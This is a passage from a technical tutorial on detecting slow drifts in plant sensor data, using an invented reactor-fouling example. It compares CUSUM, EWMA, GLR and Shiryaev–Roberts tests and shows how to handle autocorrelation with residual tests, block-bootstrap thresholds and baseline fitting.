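The added 1.166 allows for the score usually overshooting the threshold when it crosses. Here 2kb is 4.58, which gives an interval of 738 hours, about a month. For the three CUSUM designs in a table further below, the formula gives 1,743, 1,755 and 1,777 readings, all within 3% of the published interval of about 1,730. Replacing k with k − μ in the formula gives the average delay for a sudden shift of size μ, which is 29 hours for a shift of 0.5.

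F. F. Gan calculated ramp delays for this design in 1992. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces the figures, which give an average delay of 52.0 hours for a drift of 0.01. The noise-free formula overestimates this delay by 13 hours because it ignores the effect of the floor at zero, which limits the score's downward swings but not its upward ones, so noise raises the score on average.

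The formula becomes less accurate as the drift slows. At β = 0.001 it gives a delay of 376 hours, while Gan's figure is 187. At β = 0.0001 it gives 2,900 hours, while Gan's figure is 475, not far below the 738 hours a clean plant would take to produce an alarm. Most alarms at that drift are false alarms that happen to coincide with a real loss, so a short average delay does not by itself prove that a test responds to the drift. This matters little for the invented plant, where a loss that slow would take more than eleven years to reach the unsafe limit.

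The table below compares the fixed limits with the CUSUM. In the last column, fouling is twice as fast, so it reaches the unsafe limit in 500 hours instead of 1,000.

| Test | False-alarm interval, hours | Alarm, fouling at 0.02 points an hour | Alarm, fouling at 0.04 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 738 | hour 52 | hour 35 |
| Single reading below 24% | 741 | hour 92 | hour 58 |
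| Single reading below 15% | practically infinite | hour 540 | hour 280 |
| *Latest useful alarm* | | *hour 664* | *hour 164* |

The mean reaches the 15% limit only at hour 750, but because readings scatter around the mean, the first one falls below the limit about 210 hours earlier. At the expected rate of fouling, that alarm comes with about five days to spare. If the reactor fouls twice as fast, the alarm comes nearly five days too late, while the CUSUM still leaves more than five days to spare.

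A limit of 24% also detects the change early enough in both cases, and at equal false-alarm intervals the CUSUM detects it only 40 hours sooner at the expected rate. The gap widens when false alarms must be rarer, as in a plant with hundreds of signals. Raising h from 8 to 16 lengthens the CUSUM's false-alarm interval to about 42,600 hours, or nearly five years, and by the noise-free formula the delay rises only from 65 to 82 hours. A single-reading limit with the same false-alarm interval would be 21.9% and would take about 195 hours to detect the change.

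### Theory for a change that keeps growing

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, explain why rare false alarms cost so little on a ramp. They start from the expected evidence in one reading, which is the average logarithm of its likelihood ratio after the change. For a normal reading whose mean has shifted by m standard deviations, this is m²/2. Adding it up over the first n readings gives what they call the growth function, g(n). A sudden shift has g(n) = nδ²/2, a straight line. On a ramp the shift after i readings is βi, so

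g(n) ≈ β²n³/6.

In the invented plant that amounts to 0.2 after one day, 1.8 after two and 6.2 after three.

They prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no test can have a worst-case delay much below the n at which g(n) equals the natural logarithm of ARL0. For a ramp, this n is (6·ln ARL0/β²)^{1/3}. Squaring the false-alarm interval doubles its logarithm, so the delay doubles for a sudden shift but grows by only 26% for a ramp.

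The bound holds only in the limit of long false-alarm intervals, so the actual delay at ordinary intervals can be well below it. For a false-alarm interval of 740 hours and β = 0.01, the bound is 73 hours, but the plain CUSUM averages 52. For a sudden shift of 0.5, the corresponding bound is 53 hours, and the CUSUM takes 29. An engineer should therefore take the delay from a simulation or a table and use the theory to predict how it scales.

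The theory also covers the other shapes of degradation. Liang and colleagues analyze a mean that grows exponentially, which is close to the convex shape in the first section, and find that the delay grows only as the logarithm of the evidence required. Their theory covers a fading change too, provided the evidence per reading falls more slowly than 1/n. The reactor temperature does not meet this condition because the controller makes the error shrink geometrically.

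A window-limited CUSUM can reach the bound when the ramp's slope is known. For every possible starting time within a window of recent readings, it adds up the log-likelihood ratios for a ramp starting then, and takes the largest sum. A single running score is not enough, because a ramp that began yesterday and one that began last week imply different means today. If the slope is unknown, the test also searches over slopes. This much calculation can be a burden for a signal sampled thousands of times a second, but it is trivial for hourly readings and a window of 1,000 hours.

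*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews a similar result for the simpler problem of deciding between two fixed hypotheses, where Wald's classical sequential test remains nearly optimal if the evidence grows as a power of time. Guarantees about false alarms are harder to extend. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) extends the delay results to signals whose distribution depends on when the change began, but leaves open whether the standard proof for the false-alarm interval still holds. Setting the threshold by simulating clean data avoids the problem.

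### Designing for the least detectable change

Engineers rarely know the slope in advance. One option is to design the test for the hardest case that still matters. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2025) defines the least favourable change as the one under which the test's likelihood ratios tend to be smallest. A test that is optimal for that change has the best worst-case performance over the whole family of changes, and it keeps the simple one-line update of the CUSUM. A GLR search or an average over possible changes generally lacks such a simple update.

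Their model lets the distribution after the change depend on the date, but not on how long ago the change began. Their result therefore does not directly cover fouling that may begin at any hour, because the distribution then depends on how long ago the fouling began.

A weaker assumption about the fault does fit a slow change. In *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, Liang and Veeravalli (2021) assume only that the mean after the change stays at or above some value η, though it may vary. For normally distributed readings, their test reduces to the ordinary CUSUM with k = η/2. They also derive a version for small shifts that needs only the mean and variance of the clean data, which helps because valve readings are seldom exactly normal.

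This gives the CUSUM a partial guarantee on a ramp. With k = 0.25, η is 0.5, and the fouling passes that level at hour 50. From then on, the average delay is at most 29 hours, the average for a sudden shift of 0.5, so the alarm comes by hour 79 on average. The guarantee holds for fouling of any shape, as long as the loss stays above one point of valve travel after hour 50.

The general bound on false alarms is much less useful. It guarantees a mean interval between false alarms of at least e^{2kh}, which is 55 hours for this design, while Siegmund's approximation gives 738. An engineer using the bound to set the threshold would need h = 13.2 to guarantee 740 hours.

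### Tests matched to a ramp

If the loss really is linear, the test can search for a line instead of a step. For a ramp that starts after reading j, the GLR score becomes

(1·x_{j+1} + 2·x_{j+2} + … + n·x_{j+n})² / (2(1² + 2² + … + n²)), with n = t − j,

and the test again takes the largest value over all j. On the five readings above the largest value is 2.48, for a ramp that starts with the first reading and rises by 0.3 standard deviations an hour.

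*The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation from Virginia Tech, compares a GLR chart designed for ramps with one designed for steps. The ramp chart's only tuning parameter is its control limit, and it estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. When the change was truly linear, the ramp chart detected it sooner than the step chart over a wide range of drift rates and estimated its start more accurately.

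The ramp version is probably only slightly faster than the step version. On a noise-free ramp of n readings, the step version gets its highest score, 4β²n³/27, from the last two-thirds of the readings. The ramp version scores β²n³/6. The step version's score is therefore eight-ninths as high, and since both scores grow as the cube of time, it takes only about 4% longer to reach the same threshold. Its error in the starting date is more serious. If the ramp starts at hour 0 and the alarm comes at hour 60, the step version will put the start near hour 20, which could lead an investigator to blame an unrelated event in the plant that day.

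An adaptive CUSUM estimates the size of the change as readings arrive. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*, use the readings since the score was last zero, excluding the current one, and set a minimum of 0.25 for the estimated shift in the mean. This keeps the update simple. On a ramp, however, the average since the start is only half the current value, so the method, applied to the mean alone, would collect about three-quarters of the available evidence and take about 10% longer to detect the change than a test given the true slope.

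### Comparisons under drift

Gan also calculated delays for the EWMA, in 1991, and Knoth lists the results. All three designs have limits on both sides and a false-alarm interval of 500 readings. The table gives the average number of readings until an alarm.

| Drift per reading, in standard deviations | λ = 0.676 | λ = 0.242 | λ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
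| 0.01 (the invented plant) | 81.7 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 4.28 | 5.25 |

A small λ gives the test a long memory, which helps it detect slow drifts but delays detection of very fast ones by about one reading. A small λ is therefore a good choice for monitoring slow degradation.

Zou, Liu and Wang (*Metrika*, 2009) compared five schemes: the CUSUM, the EWMA, a generalized EWMA that searches over λ, and GLR tests for a step and a linear trend. They concluded that the GLR test for a trend performs best overall when the false-alarm interval is very long. They also found that the generalized EWMA, too, gives balanced protection against drifts of different sizes at practical intervals. Knoth reproduces their CUSUM and EWMA figures for a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 readings.

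| Drift per reading | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.111 | EWMA, λ = 0.231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 215 | 253 | 297 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.43 |

The EWMA detects the plant's drift slightly sooner than the CUSUM, although in theory the CUSUM is better for a sudden shift. The difference between the two slowest-tuned designs is 1.3 hours, which is negligible for a plant that needs two weeks to arrange cleaning. Tuning matters more, since raising k from 0.25 to 0.75 delays detection by 12 hours at a drift of 0.01. The noise-free formula overestimates this added delay, giving 34 hours.

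Shiryaev–Roberts detects a slow drift about as quickly as both. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift* reports a simulated delay of 50.2 readings at a drift of 0.01 and a false-alarm interval of 500. Shortening the CUSUM's false-alarm interval from 738 to 500 would cut its delay by about two hours, also to about 50 readings.

Some charts promoted as sensitive to drift are unsuitable for detecting fouling. The "mean drift" EWMA that Louw and colleagues build on compares each reading with limits centred on the previous EWMA value. On a steady ramp, the EWMA follows the readings, and the gap between them settles at β/λ. With λ = 0.1, that gap is 0.1 standard deviations in the invented plant, so the chart would almost never respond to the fouling. Louw and colleagues designed their version for moderate and large changes in autocorrelated data, and report that it outperformed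 the ordinary charts for such changes.

### Where the GLR test's advantage begins

The theoretical case for the GLR test is strong. In *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, Han and Tsung (2004) proved that, as the false-alarm interval grows without limit, the GLR test detects a sudden shift faster than the CUSUM and two kinds of EWMA, unless the shift is exactly the size the engineer tuned the other test for. Their 2005 paper extends the comparison to changes that vary at first and then settle. It also adds the Cuscore, a CUSUM that weights each reading by the expected shape of the change, r_i, and so sums r_i(x_i − δr_i/2). The GLR test is again faster in the limit, unless the change settles at the level the engineer designed the other test for.

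The results are less clear at the interval of about 870 readings in Han and Tsung's simulations. The table gives average delays for the fading and growing faults described earlier, with the Cuscore and the GLR test each given the correct shape.

| Size of the fault | Fading: CUSUM | Fading: Cuscore | Fading: GLR | Growing: CUSUM | Growing: Cuscore | Growing: GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 526 | 361 | 679 | 94.2 | 113 | 96.6 |
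| 1 | 128 | 68.9 | 126 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 9.30 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 3.52 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 4.27 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.37 |

The GLR test was fastest for the largest faults and slowest for the small fading one. Han and Tsung explain that an interval of 870 readings is too short for the theorem to hold. Searching over all sizes and starting times makes high scores by chance more likely, so the threshold has to be higher. At short intervals, the higher threshold can delay detection by more than the flexibility speeds it up.

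Knowing the shape of the fault did not always help either. A Cuscore with the correct shape took 113 readings to detect the growing fault of size 0.25, while one designed for the fading fault took 54.5. The fading design had a smaller allowance, which suited a small fault better. An engineer unsure of both the size and the shape should therefore get the size right first.

None of these faults keeps growing, so the simulations do not directly show which test is best for fouling. They do suggest that the GLR test becomes more attractive when a plant has so many signals that each needs a long false-alarm interval. Knoth argues in a conference abstract that routine monitoring should rely on the GLR procedure more than it does.

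### Matching the test to what is known

What the engineer knows about the drift decides most of the choice.

| What the engineer knows | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The size of a sudden shift | CUSUM with k equal to half the shift |
| The smallest loss worth an alarm, but not its course | CUSUM with k equal to half that loss |
| That the drift is slow, and roughly how slow | CUSUM with a small k, or EWMA with a small λ |
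| That the loss is linear, but not its rate | GLR test for a ramp |
| Neither the size nor the shape | GLR test for a step, with a long false-alarm interval |

A single-reading limit is worth keeping alongside any of these tests because it responds at once to a large jump, such as one caused by a valve sticking open. However, its false alarms add to those of the main test.

For the invented plant, the CUSUM with k = 0.25 is a reasonable choice. Its delay is within a few hours of the best published figures for this drift, and it also suits the one-point jumps that a controller update might cause. An operator can check the score by hand, which is harder with a search over a thousand starting times. After an alarm, the maintenance team can run the GLR test for a ramp on the stored readings to estimate when the fouling began.

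## Fitting a baseline to autocorrelated plant data

The CUSUM chosen in the previous section gives a false alarm about once every 738 hours if hourly readings are independent. In the invented plant, consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.9, so the same test would probably raise a false alarm every few days. To prevent this, an engineer has to estimate the autocorrelation from baseline data and then correct either the threshold or the readings.

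### Where autocorrelation comes from

Readings become autocorrelated when they arrive faster than disturbances die out, as Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*. Chemical plants are especially prone to this. The causes include the inertia of large batches, the continuous flow of material, and feedback and feedforward control, according to Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*.

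The simplest description is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

x_t = φ·x_{t−1} + a_t.

Here x is the standardised valve reading from the previous section, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the reactor is clean. The coefficient φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. The innovation a_t is the part of each reading that the previous one does not predict. Innovations are independent, and their variance must be 1 − φ² for x to keep a variance of 1. With φ = 0.9, their standard deviation, σ_a, is 0.436, or 0.87 points of valve travel.

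Readings j hours apart have a correlation of φ^j, so the variance of a sum of n readings is

n + 2·[(n − 1)φ + (n − 2)φ² + … + φ^{n−1}].

Divided by n, this approaches 1 + 2(φ + φ² + …) as n grows, which equals

(1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so the average of a long run of hourly readings is only as precise as the average of one-nineteenth as many independent readings. Sampling more often over the same period does not help. If the same valve sent a reading every minute, φ would be 0.998 and the factor about 1,140, so sixty times as many readings would contain practically the same information about the mean.

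### What happens to an uncorrected test

A CUSUM adds up readings, so positive correlation between them makes its score vary much more than a threshold for independent readings allows. Johnson and Bagshaw's 1974 approximation for a CUSUM with no allowance gives a false-alarm interval of about h² divided by the factor above. An interval of 500 readings would fall to 167 at φ = 0.5 and to 26 at φ = 0.9. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) derives a formula for a related chart, checks it against simulations, and also finds that the interval shrinks as positive correlation grows.

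A factory had the same problem with its temperature readings. According to *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), ordinary control charts would have stopped the process far more often than the factory's existing rules did. The factory wanted simple stopping rules, so it did not model the autocorrelation.

For the 24% limit on single readings, however, autocorrelation roughly doubles the time between false alarms. The valve spends the same share of its time below 24% either way, but autocorrelation groups those hours into clusters, and each cluster counts as one alarm.

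### Wider limits on the raw readings

One remedy is to keep the readings as they are and widen the limits. For an EWMA of AR(1) data, the usual variance has to be multiplied by

(1 + φ(1 − λ))/(1 − φ(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, autocorrelation makes the variance of the EWMA 9.5 times as large and its standard deviation 3.1 times as large. The limit of 0.62 in the previous section would have to rise to 1.91. If nobody raised it, the EWMA of a clean reactor would be above the limit about a fifth of the time. *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data* (Zhang, 1999) describes a chart of this type that computes the variance from the autocorrelations at all lags, so it does not require an AR(1) model.

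The drawback is a longer delay before the alarm. On a ramp of 0.01 per hour, the average of the EWMA reaches 0.62 after about 71 hours and 1.91 after about 200, although scatter triggers both alarms earlier. The chart does, however, stay in units that an operator understands. For a CUSUM without an allowance, Johnson and Bagshaw's approximation multiplies the threshold by √19, or about 4.4. With an allowance, the scaling is less simple, and finding the threshold by simulation is safer.

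### Tests on residuals

The other common remedy is to subtract the one-step prediction and test what is left:

e_t = x_t − φ·x_{t−1}.

While the reactor is clean and φ is correct, e_t equals the innovation a_t. The residuals divided by σ_a are then independent with a standard deviation of 1, so the tests and thresholds of the previous section apply unchanged.

The difficulty comes after a change. Suppose the mean of x jumps by δ and stays there. The first prediction still uses a reading from before the jump, so the first residual shifts by the full δ. The next prediction uses a reading that already contains the jump and rises by φδ, so the residual shifts by only

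δ − φδ = (1 − φ)δ,

and remains there. Statisticians call this forecast recovery. In the invented plant, 10% of the shift is left after the first hour. Models that use several past readings behave in much the same way. After a few transitional readings, the remaining fraction is 1 minus the sum of the coefficients, as Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) show in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*.

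*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) is consistent with this, although it calls the correlation "completely irrelevant" when only the mean changes, because the likelihood ratio is then the same as for independent data. Its model puts the change in the constant term, μ in x_t = μ + φx_{t−1} + a_t. Raising that constant by μ eventually raises the level by μ/(1 − φ), so a level shift of δ corresponds to a change of only (1 − φ)δ in the constant. The test is still the CUSUM, which Moustakides proved optimal for this case too, but it has a much smaller shift to detect.

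### How much slower detection becomes

Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, simulated several residual tests with a false-alarm interval of 500 readings. They tuned the EWMA separately for each size of step. Their Cuscore and GLR tests are designed to detect the pattern that forecast recovery leaves in the residuals, and the GLR test searches a window of 20 readings. The table gives average detection delays, measured in readings.

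| Step, in innovation standard deviations | EWMA, φ = 0 | EWMA, φ = 0.9 | Cuscore, φ = 0.9 | GLR, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 354 | 376 | 474 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 130 | 138 | 325 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 8.0 | 14.9 |

The rise in delay from 28 to 354 readings overstates the effect of autocorrelation on a given loss, because the table measures steps in standard deviations of the innovations, not of the readings. At φ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the readings is 2.3 times that of the innovations, so a step of 0.5 in the table is only 0.44 points of valve travel in the invented plant. A loss of one point, which is half the standard deviation of the readings, is a step of 1.15 in the table. Its delay is therefore between 130 and 354 readings, compared with 28 if the readings were independent.

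The first residual matters most for large steps, and the Cuscore detects them much better than the EWMA because it gives that residual extra weight. When Chin and Apley used a computer to find the best linear filter for steps of 3 and 4, the result combined a single-reading limit with an EWMA, which supports keeping a single-reading limit alongside the main test. But fouling begins without a jump, so a test for slow fouling gains almost nothing from the first residual.

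### Raw readings or residuals

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to chart the original observations or the residuals. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that a multivariate chart consistently performed better on the original observations than on residuals, and Zhang warns that a chart of single residuals can be poor at detection. But Chin and Apley chose residual charts, which they say generally perform better and are easier to design. They cite work in which an EWMA on residuals balanced performance and robustness better than one on raw readings.

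Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing tests with and without memory. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, a single raw reading has moved by 1 of its own standard deviations, while a single residual has moved by 0.1/0.436, or 0.23. A chart that judges each residual alone is therefore at a large disadvantage. But residuals are independent and raw readings are not, so a test that adds them up recovers the difference. The evidence per residual is proportional to

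(1 − φ)²/(1 − φ²) = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ),

which is one-nineteenth of what an independent reading would provide, exactly the loss that the variance of a long sum showed. With a CUSUM or a slow EWMA, an engineer can choose either remedy mainly for convenience.

Fan and colleagues compared three versions of a GLR test. The first ignored the autocorrelation but used a higher threshold to compensate, the second looked for an ordinary step in the residuals, and the third used the exact pattern of forecast recovery. All three performed about equally when autocorrelation was weak and the coefficients were known, but the third was fastest when autocorrelation was strong. On three sets of network data, each with about 800,000 readings, the third version signalled 4,030, 2,697 and 2,890 changes, against 889, 813 and 1,340 for the first. The true number of changes was unknown, so the larger counts alone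 do not prove better detection. For changes that both versions found, the average delay was 1 to 6 readings with the third version, against 6 to 42 with the first.

### Fewer readings, or averages

An engineer can also reduce the autocorrelation by keeping only one reading in N. In *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) warn that this makes the reaction N times slower and may not always work. The warning is sound for a sudden failure, since a stuck valve could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours with one reading a day.

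Keeping only one reading a day does much less harm when the loss is slow. In the invented plant, readings 24 hours apart have a correlation of only 0.08, and one reading a day retains about two-thirds of the evidence about a lasting shift that all 24 contain. Because evidence from a ramp grows as the cube of time, losing a third of it lengthens the time to detection by only about 14%.

Daily averages retain nearly all the evidence. However, consecutive averages still have a correlation of about 0.26, so a threshold for independent data would be somewhat too low. Averages also respond slowly to a jump late in the day, so an engineer who uses them should keep the single-reading limit running on the hourly data.

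### Thresholds from a block bootstrap

A block bootstrap finds the threshold without a formula for the autocorrelation. It works as follows:

1. Take a baseline in which nothing has changed and cut it into overlapping blocks of L consecutive readings.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial record.
3. Run the CUSUM on many such records and average the time to the first alarm.
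4. Raise h if the average is too short, lower it if it is too long, and repeat.

Each block preserves the dependence between its own readings, and the method doesn't assume that readings are normally distributed. In *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021) applied it to counts from 278 observatories, where counting errors drift as staff and telescopes change. To detect slow deviations, the team smoothed the data over a year, used blocks of 54 days and aimed for a false-alarm interval of 200. With k = 0.75, the threshold was 19. Siegmund's approximation gives about 2.9 for independent normal readings with the same interval, so ignoring the dependence would have set the threshold at less than a sixth of the value needed.

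The result depends heavily on the block length. Readings in different blocks are unrelated, so the artificial record loses any dependence that extends beyond a block. The Python package that *gridcp* (2026) describes sets the block length by default to the cube root of the number of baseline readings. For 2,000 hourly readings, that gives blocks of 12 hours. At φ = 0.9, such blocks reproduce a variance factor of 8.2 instead of 19, so the resulting threshold would be too low. Blocks of a week would reproduce 17.9.

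The drawback of long blocks is that the baseline contains few of them, since 2,000 hours is only about 12 weeks. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) shows the trade-off for a related method, which shuffles blocks instead of drawing them with replacement. In a test series of 120 readings with φ = 0.5, longer blocks brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target but reduced the probability of detecting a real shift from 0.704 to 0.220. The longest blocks had 20 readings, so there were only six to rearrange.

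Mathieu and colleagues chose the block length by comparing the autocorrelation of the artificial records with that of the data, and stopped lengthening the blocks when the match no longer improved much. This is better than a default based only on the number of readings.

### How much baseline data the fit needs

Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 readings as the standard guideline for setting up a control chart, which is far too few for the invented plant. At φ = 0.9, 125 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 6.6 independent readings would. The standard error is 0.78 points, and fouling takes 39 hours to cause a loss of that size.

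The coefficient is uncertain too, with a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), which is 0.04 for 125 readings. The usual estimates also tend to be too low in short records, here by about 0.03. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,900 readings, or 79 days.

Errors this small matter because a slow test responds to the long-run behaviour of the residuals. If the fitted coefficient is φ̂ and the true one is φ, the long-run standard deviation of the residuals is off by a factor of

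(1 − φ̂)/(1 − φ).

Chin and Apley simulated errors in the fitted φ for a process with φ near 0.9 and an additional moving-average term. They designed their EWMA to give a false alarm every 500 readings on average, using a fitted φ of 0.9. The interval rose to 612 readings when the true φ was 0.89 and to 906 when it was 0.87. Dividing 500 by the square of (1 − fitted φ)/(1 − true φ) gives 605 and 845, so this simple formula accounts for most of the increase.

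In those cases the fitted coefficient was too high, which makes false alarms rarer but also removes more of a real shift from the residuals. A coefficient that is too low has the opposite effect. If an engineer fitted 0.87 to the invented plant, where the true value is 0.9, the long-run variance of the residuals would be 69% too large, and the CUSUM's false-alarm interval would fall from 738 hours to very roughly 200.

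Fan and colleagues found that with strong autocorrelation and few baseline readings, a test that used a fitted model detected changes more slowly than one that ignored autocorrelation. The fitted model gave faster detection only when the baseline was longer. To set a threshold that allows for typical fitting errors, they simulate a baseline and a monitoring period from the fitted model, refit the coefficients to the simulated baseline, run the test with those coefficients, and record its highest score. They repeat this many times and use the recorded scores to set the threshold.

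They also advise including too many past readings in the model rather than too few. In their simulations, unneeded coefficients reduced power only a little, while missing ones reduced it much more. Measurement noise often makes a richer model necessary. The Virginia Tech dissertation *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* studies an AR(1) process observed through such noise. Suppose the valve position follows an AR(1) model with φ = 0.95, and the stem sensor contributes 5% of the total variance as independent noise. Neighbouring readings then have a correlation of 0.90, as in the invented plant, but the variance factor for long sums is 37 instead of 19. An engineer who checked only neighbouring readings would miss this, but a plot of the autocorrelation at longer distances would reveal it, because the correlation at 24 hours would be 0.28 instead of 0.08.

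The invented plant also cannot supply 1,900 clean hours in a row, because fouling uses up the whole margin in 1,000 hours. The engineer would have to combine the clean periods after several cleanings, fitting a separate mean to each period and one φ to all of them.

### A slow drift inside the baseline

If the reactor is already fouling while the engineer collects the baseline, the fit mistakes part of the drift for autocorrelation. A steady drift makes neighbouring readings resemble each other, and an AR(1) model has no other way to account for that. Over n readings, a drift of β per reading adds a variance of about r = (βn)²/12, nearly all of which neighbouring readings share. The fitted coefficient is then about

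φ̂ = (φ + r)/(1 + r).

Suppose the engineer uses the first two weeks of fouling, 336 hours, as the baseline. With β = 0.01, r is 0.94 and the fitted coefficient is 0.948 instead of 0.9. The residuals retain only 5% of a lasting shift, half as much as they should. The fitted mean is also wrong because it reflects the reactor's state halfway through the baseline, when it had lost 3.4 points. The CUSUM would raise its alarm at about hour 500, according to the noise-free delay formula.

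Faster fouling makes the mistake worse, because a steeper drift looks more like autocorrelation. At 0.04 points an hour, the fitted coefficient would be 0.979 and the alarm would come at about hour 560, which is 60 hours after the average reserve would have reached the unsafe limit. The baseline would still look acceptable by the usual check, since its residuals would show little correlation from one hour to the next.

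A better check is to fit a straight line and the autocorrelation together, and to reject the baseline if the slope clearly differs from zero. This check needs a long run of data. In the invented plant, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0025 per hour after 336 hours, so the engineer could detect a true drift of 0.01 per hour. After only 100 hours, the standard error is about 0.015, and the engineer would miss that drift. If the engineer ignored autocorrelation, the calculated standard error would be 4.4 times too small, and the engineer would reject many good baselines.

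Mathieu and colleagues had a similar baseline problem because they expected every observatory's record to contain deviations. They compared each record with the median of the whole network, grouped the observatories by how closely they followed it, and used the more stable group of 119 observatories as the reference, after removing values more than one standard deviation from that group's average. Among other things, their charts detected a severe downward trend around 1998 at an observatory near Tokyo, which had replaced visual counts with a digital camera that missed small sunspots. A site with many similar reactors could build a reference in the same way, provided the reactors did not all foul at the same time.

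A baseline that contains a sudden change, such as a controller update, is easier to repair. *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) estimates separate means before and after the change and leaves out nearby readings, so that the change does not distort the bootstrap. This does not work for fouling, which has no stable level before or after it. Re-baselining during operation can reintroduce the same contamination, as a later section discusses.

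### Readings that almost follow a random walk

As φ approaches 1, the readings behave more like a random walk, which adds each innovation to the previous reading and has no fixed mean. Forecast recovery then removes nearly all of a shift from the residuals. If φ were 0.99 in the invented plant and the standard deviation were still 2 points, the residuals would retain 1% of a shift, and the noise-free delay would be about 500 hours.

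Some monitoring software is built on the untested assumption that plant readings follow something close to a random walk. Chang and Ghafariasl describe the common practice of predicting each reading with an EWMA of the earlier ones, which is optimal only for a particular type of wandering process. After a level shift, the EWMA gradually moves to the new level and the residual shrinks to zero, just as the reactor's temperature error does under integral control.

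If the valve really followed a random walk with the plant's hourly innovations of 0.87 points, it would typically move 28 points in 1,000 hours without any fouling, which is more than the entire margin. Testing for a change from the baseline would not address this danger, because the normal behaviour itself would be unsafe. More often, the wandering has a cause such as throughput or cooling water temperature. Correcting for these, as described earlier, lowers φ and restores a stable mean, which is better than letting a time-series model absorb their effects.

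### A change in the autocorrelation itself

Autocorrelation can also rise because the control loop has become sluggish, which deserves its own alarm. In the simple loop from the earlier section, the temperature error follows an AR(1) model with coefficient 1 − gK if the disturbance follows a random walk. If fouling made each point of valve travel 20% less effective, the coefficient would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

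For a change from φ to φ′ with the same innovations, the average evidence per reading is

(φ′ − φ)²/(2(1 − φ′²)).

Here that is 0.0078. With a false-alarm interval of 740 hours, or 7,400 readings at six-minute steps, the theory of the previous section gives a delay of around 1,140 readings, or 114 hours. Hourly temperatures would be useless for detecting a sluggish loop, because the error has almost vanished after an hour in both cases. The engineer therefore needs fast readings for this, although the extra readings don't help detect a slow loss of reserve.

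The choice of test still matters little when the coefficient changes. Polunchenko and Raghavan found the CUSUM slightly better than Shiryaev–Roberts for every combination of parameters they tried. They also found that, for a given false-alarm interval, one value of the new coefficient is harder to detect than any other, so an engineer should simulate a range of values and not only the largest change.

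Another option is to monitor the dependence without fitting a model. *Using Transcripts for Nonparametric Monitoring of Serial Dependence* (2026) proposes charts that check whether readings are independent, whatever their distribution. The paper applies them to 70 yields from a chemical batch process. With a smoothing constant of 0.25, the charts raised no alarm even though dependence was likely, and the analysis continued with constants of 0.10 and 0.05, which give the charts a longer memory. In the invented plant, such a chart should monitor the residuals. If they become dependent after months of clean operation, the fitted φ no longer describes the plant, and the CUSUM's false-alarm interval is no longer the one its designer calculated.

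### The invented plant with autocorrelation

With a sound baseline and φ = 0.9, fouling moves the average residual by 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001 an hour. The innovation's standard deviation is 0.436, so this is a drift of 0.0023 standard deviations an hour, compared with 0.01 for independent readings. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 still has a false-alarm interval of 738 hours. By the noise-free formula, its score stays at zero for 109 hours and then takes about 84 more to reach h, so the detection delay is 193 hours, compared with 65 for independent readings.

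The table uses the formula, which is again pessimistic. Interpolating between Gan's figures for drifts of 0.01 and 0.001 gives an average of roughly 120 hours.

| CUSUM on residuals, k = 0.25 | False-alarm interval, hours | Alarm, fouling at 0.02 points an hour | Alarm, fouling at 0.04 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 8 | 738 | hour 193 | hour 114 |
| h = 16 | 42,600 | hour 227 | hour 138 |
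| *Latest useful alarm* | | *hour 664* | *hour 164* |

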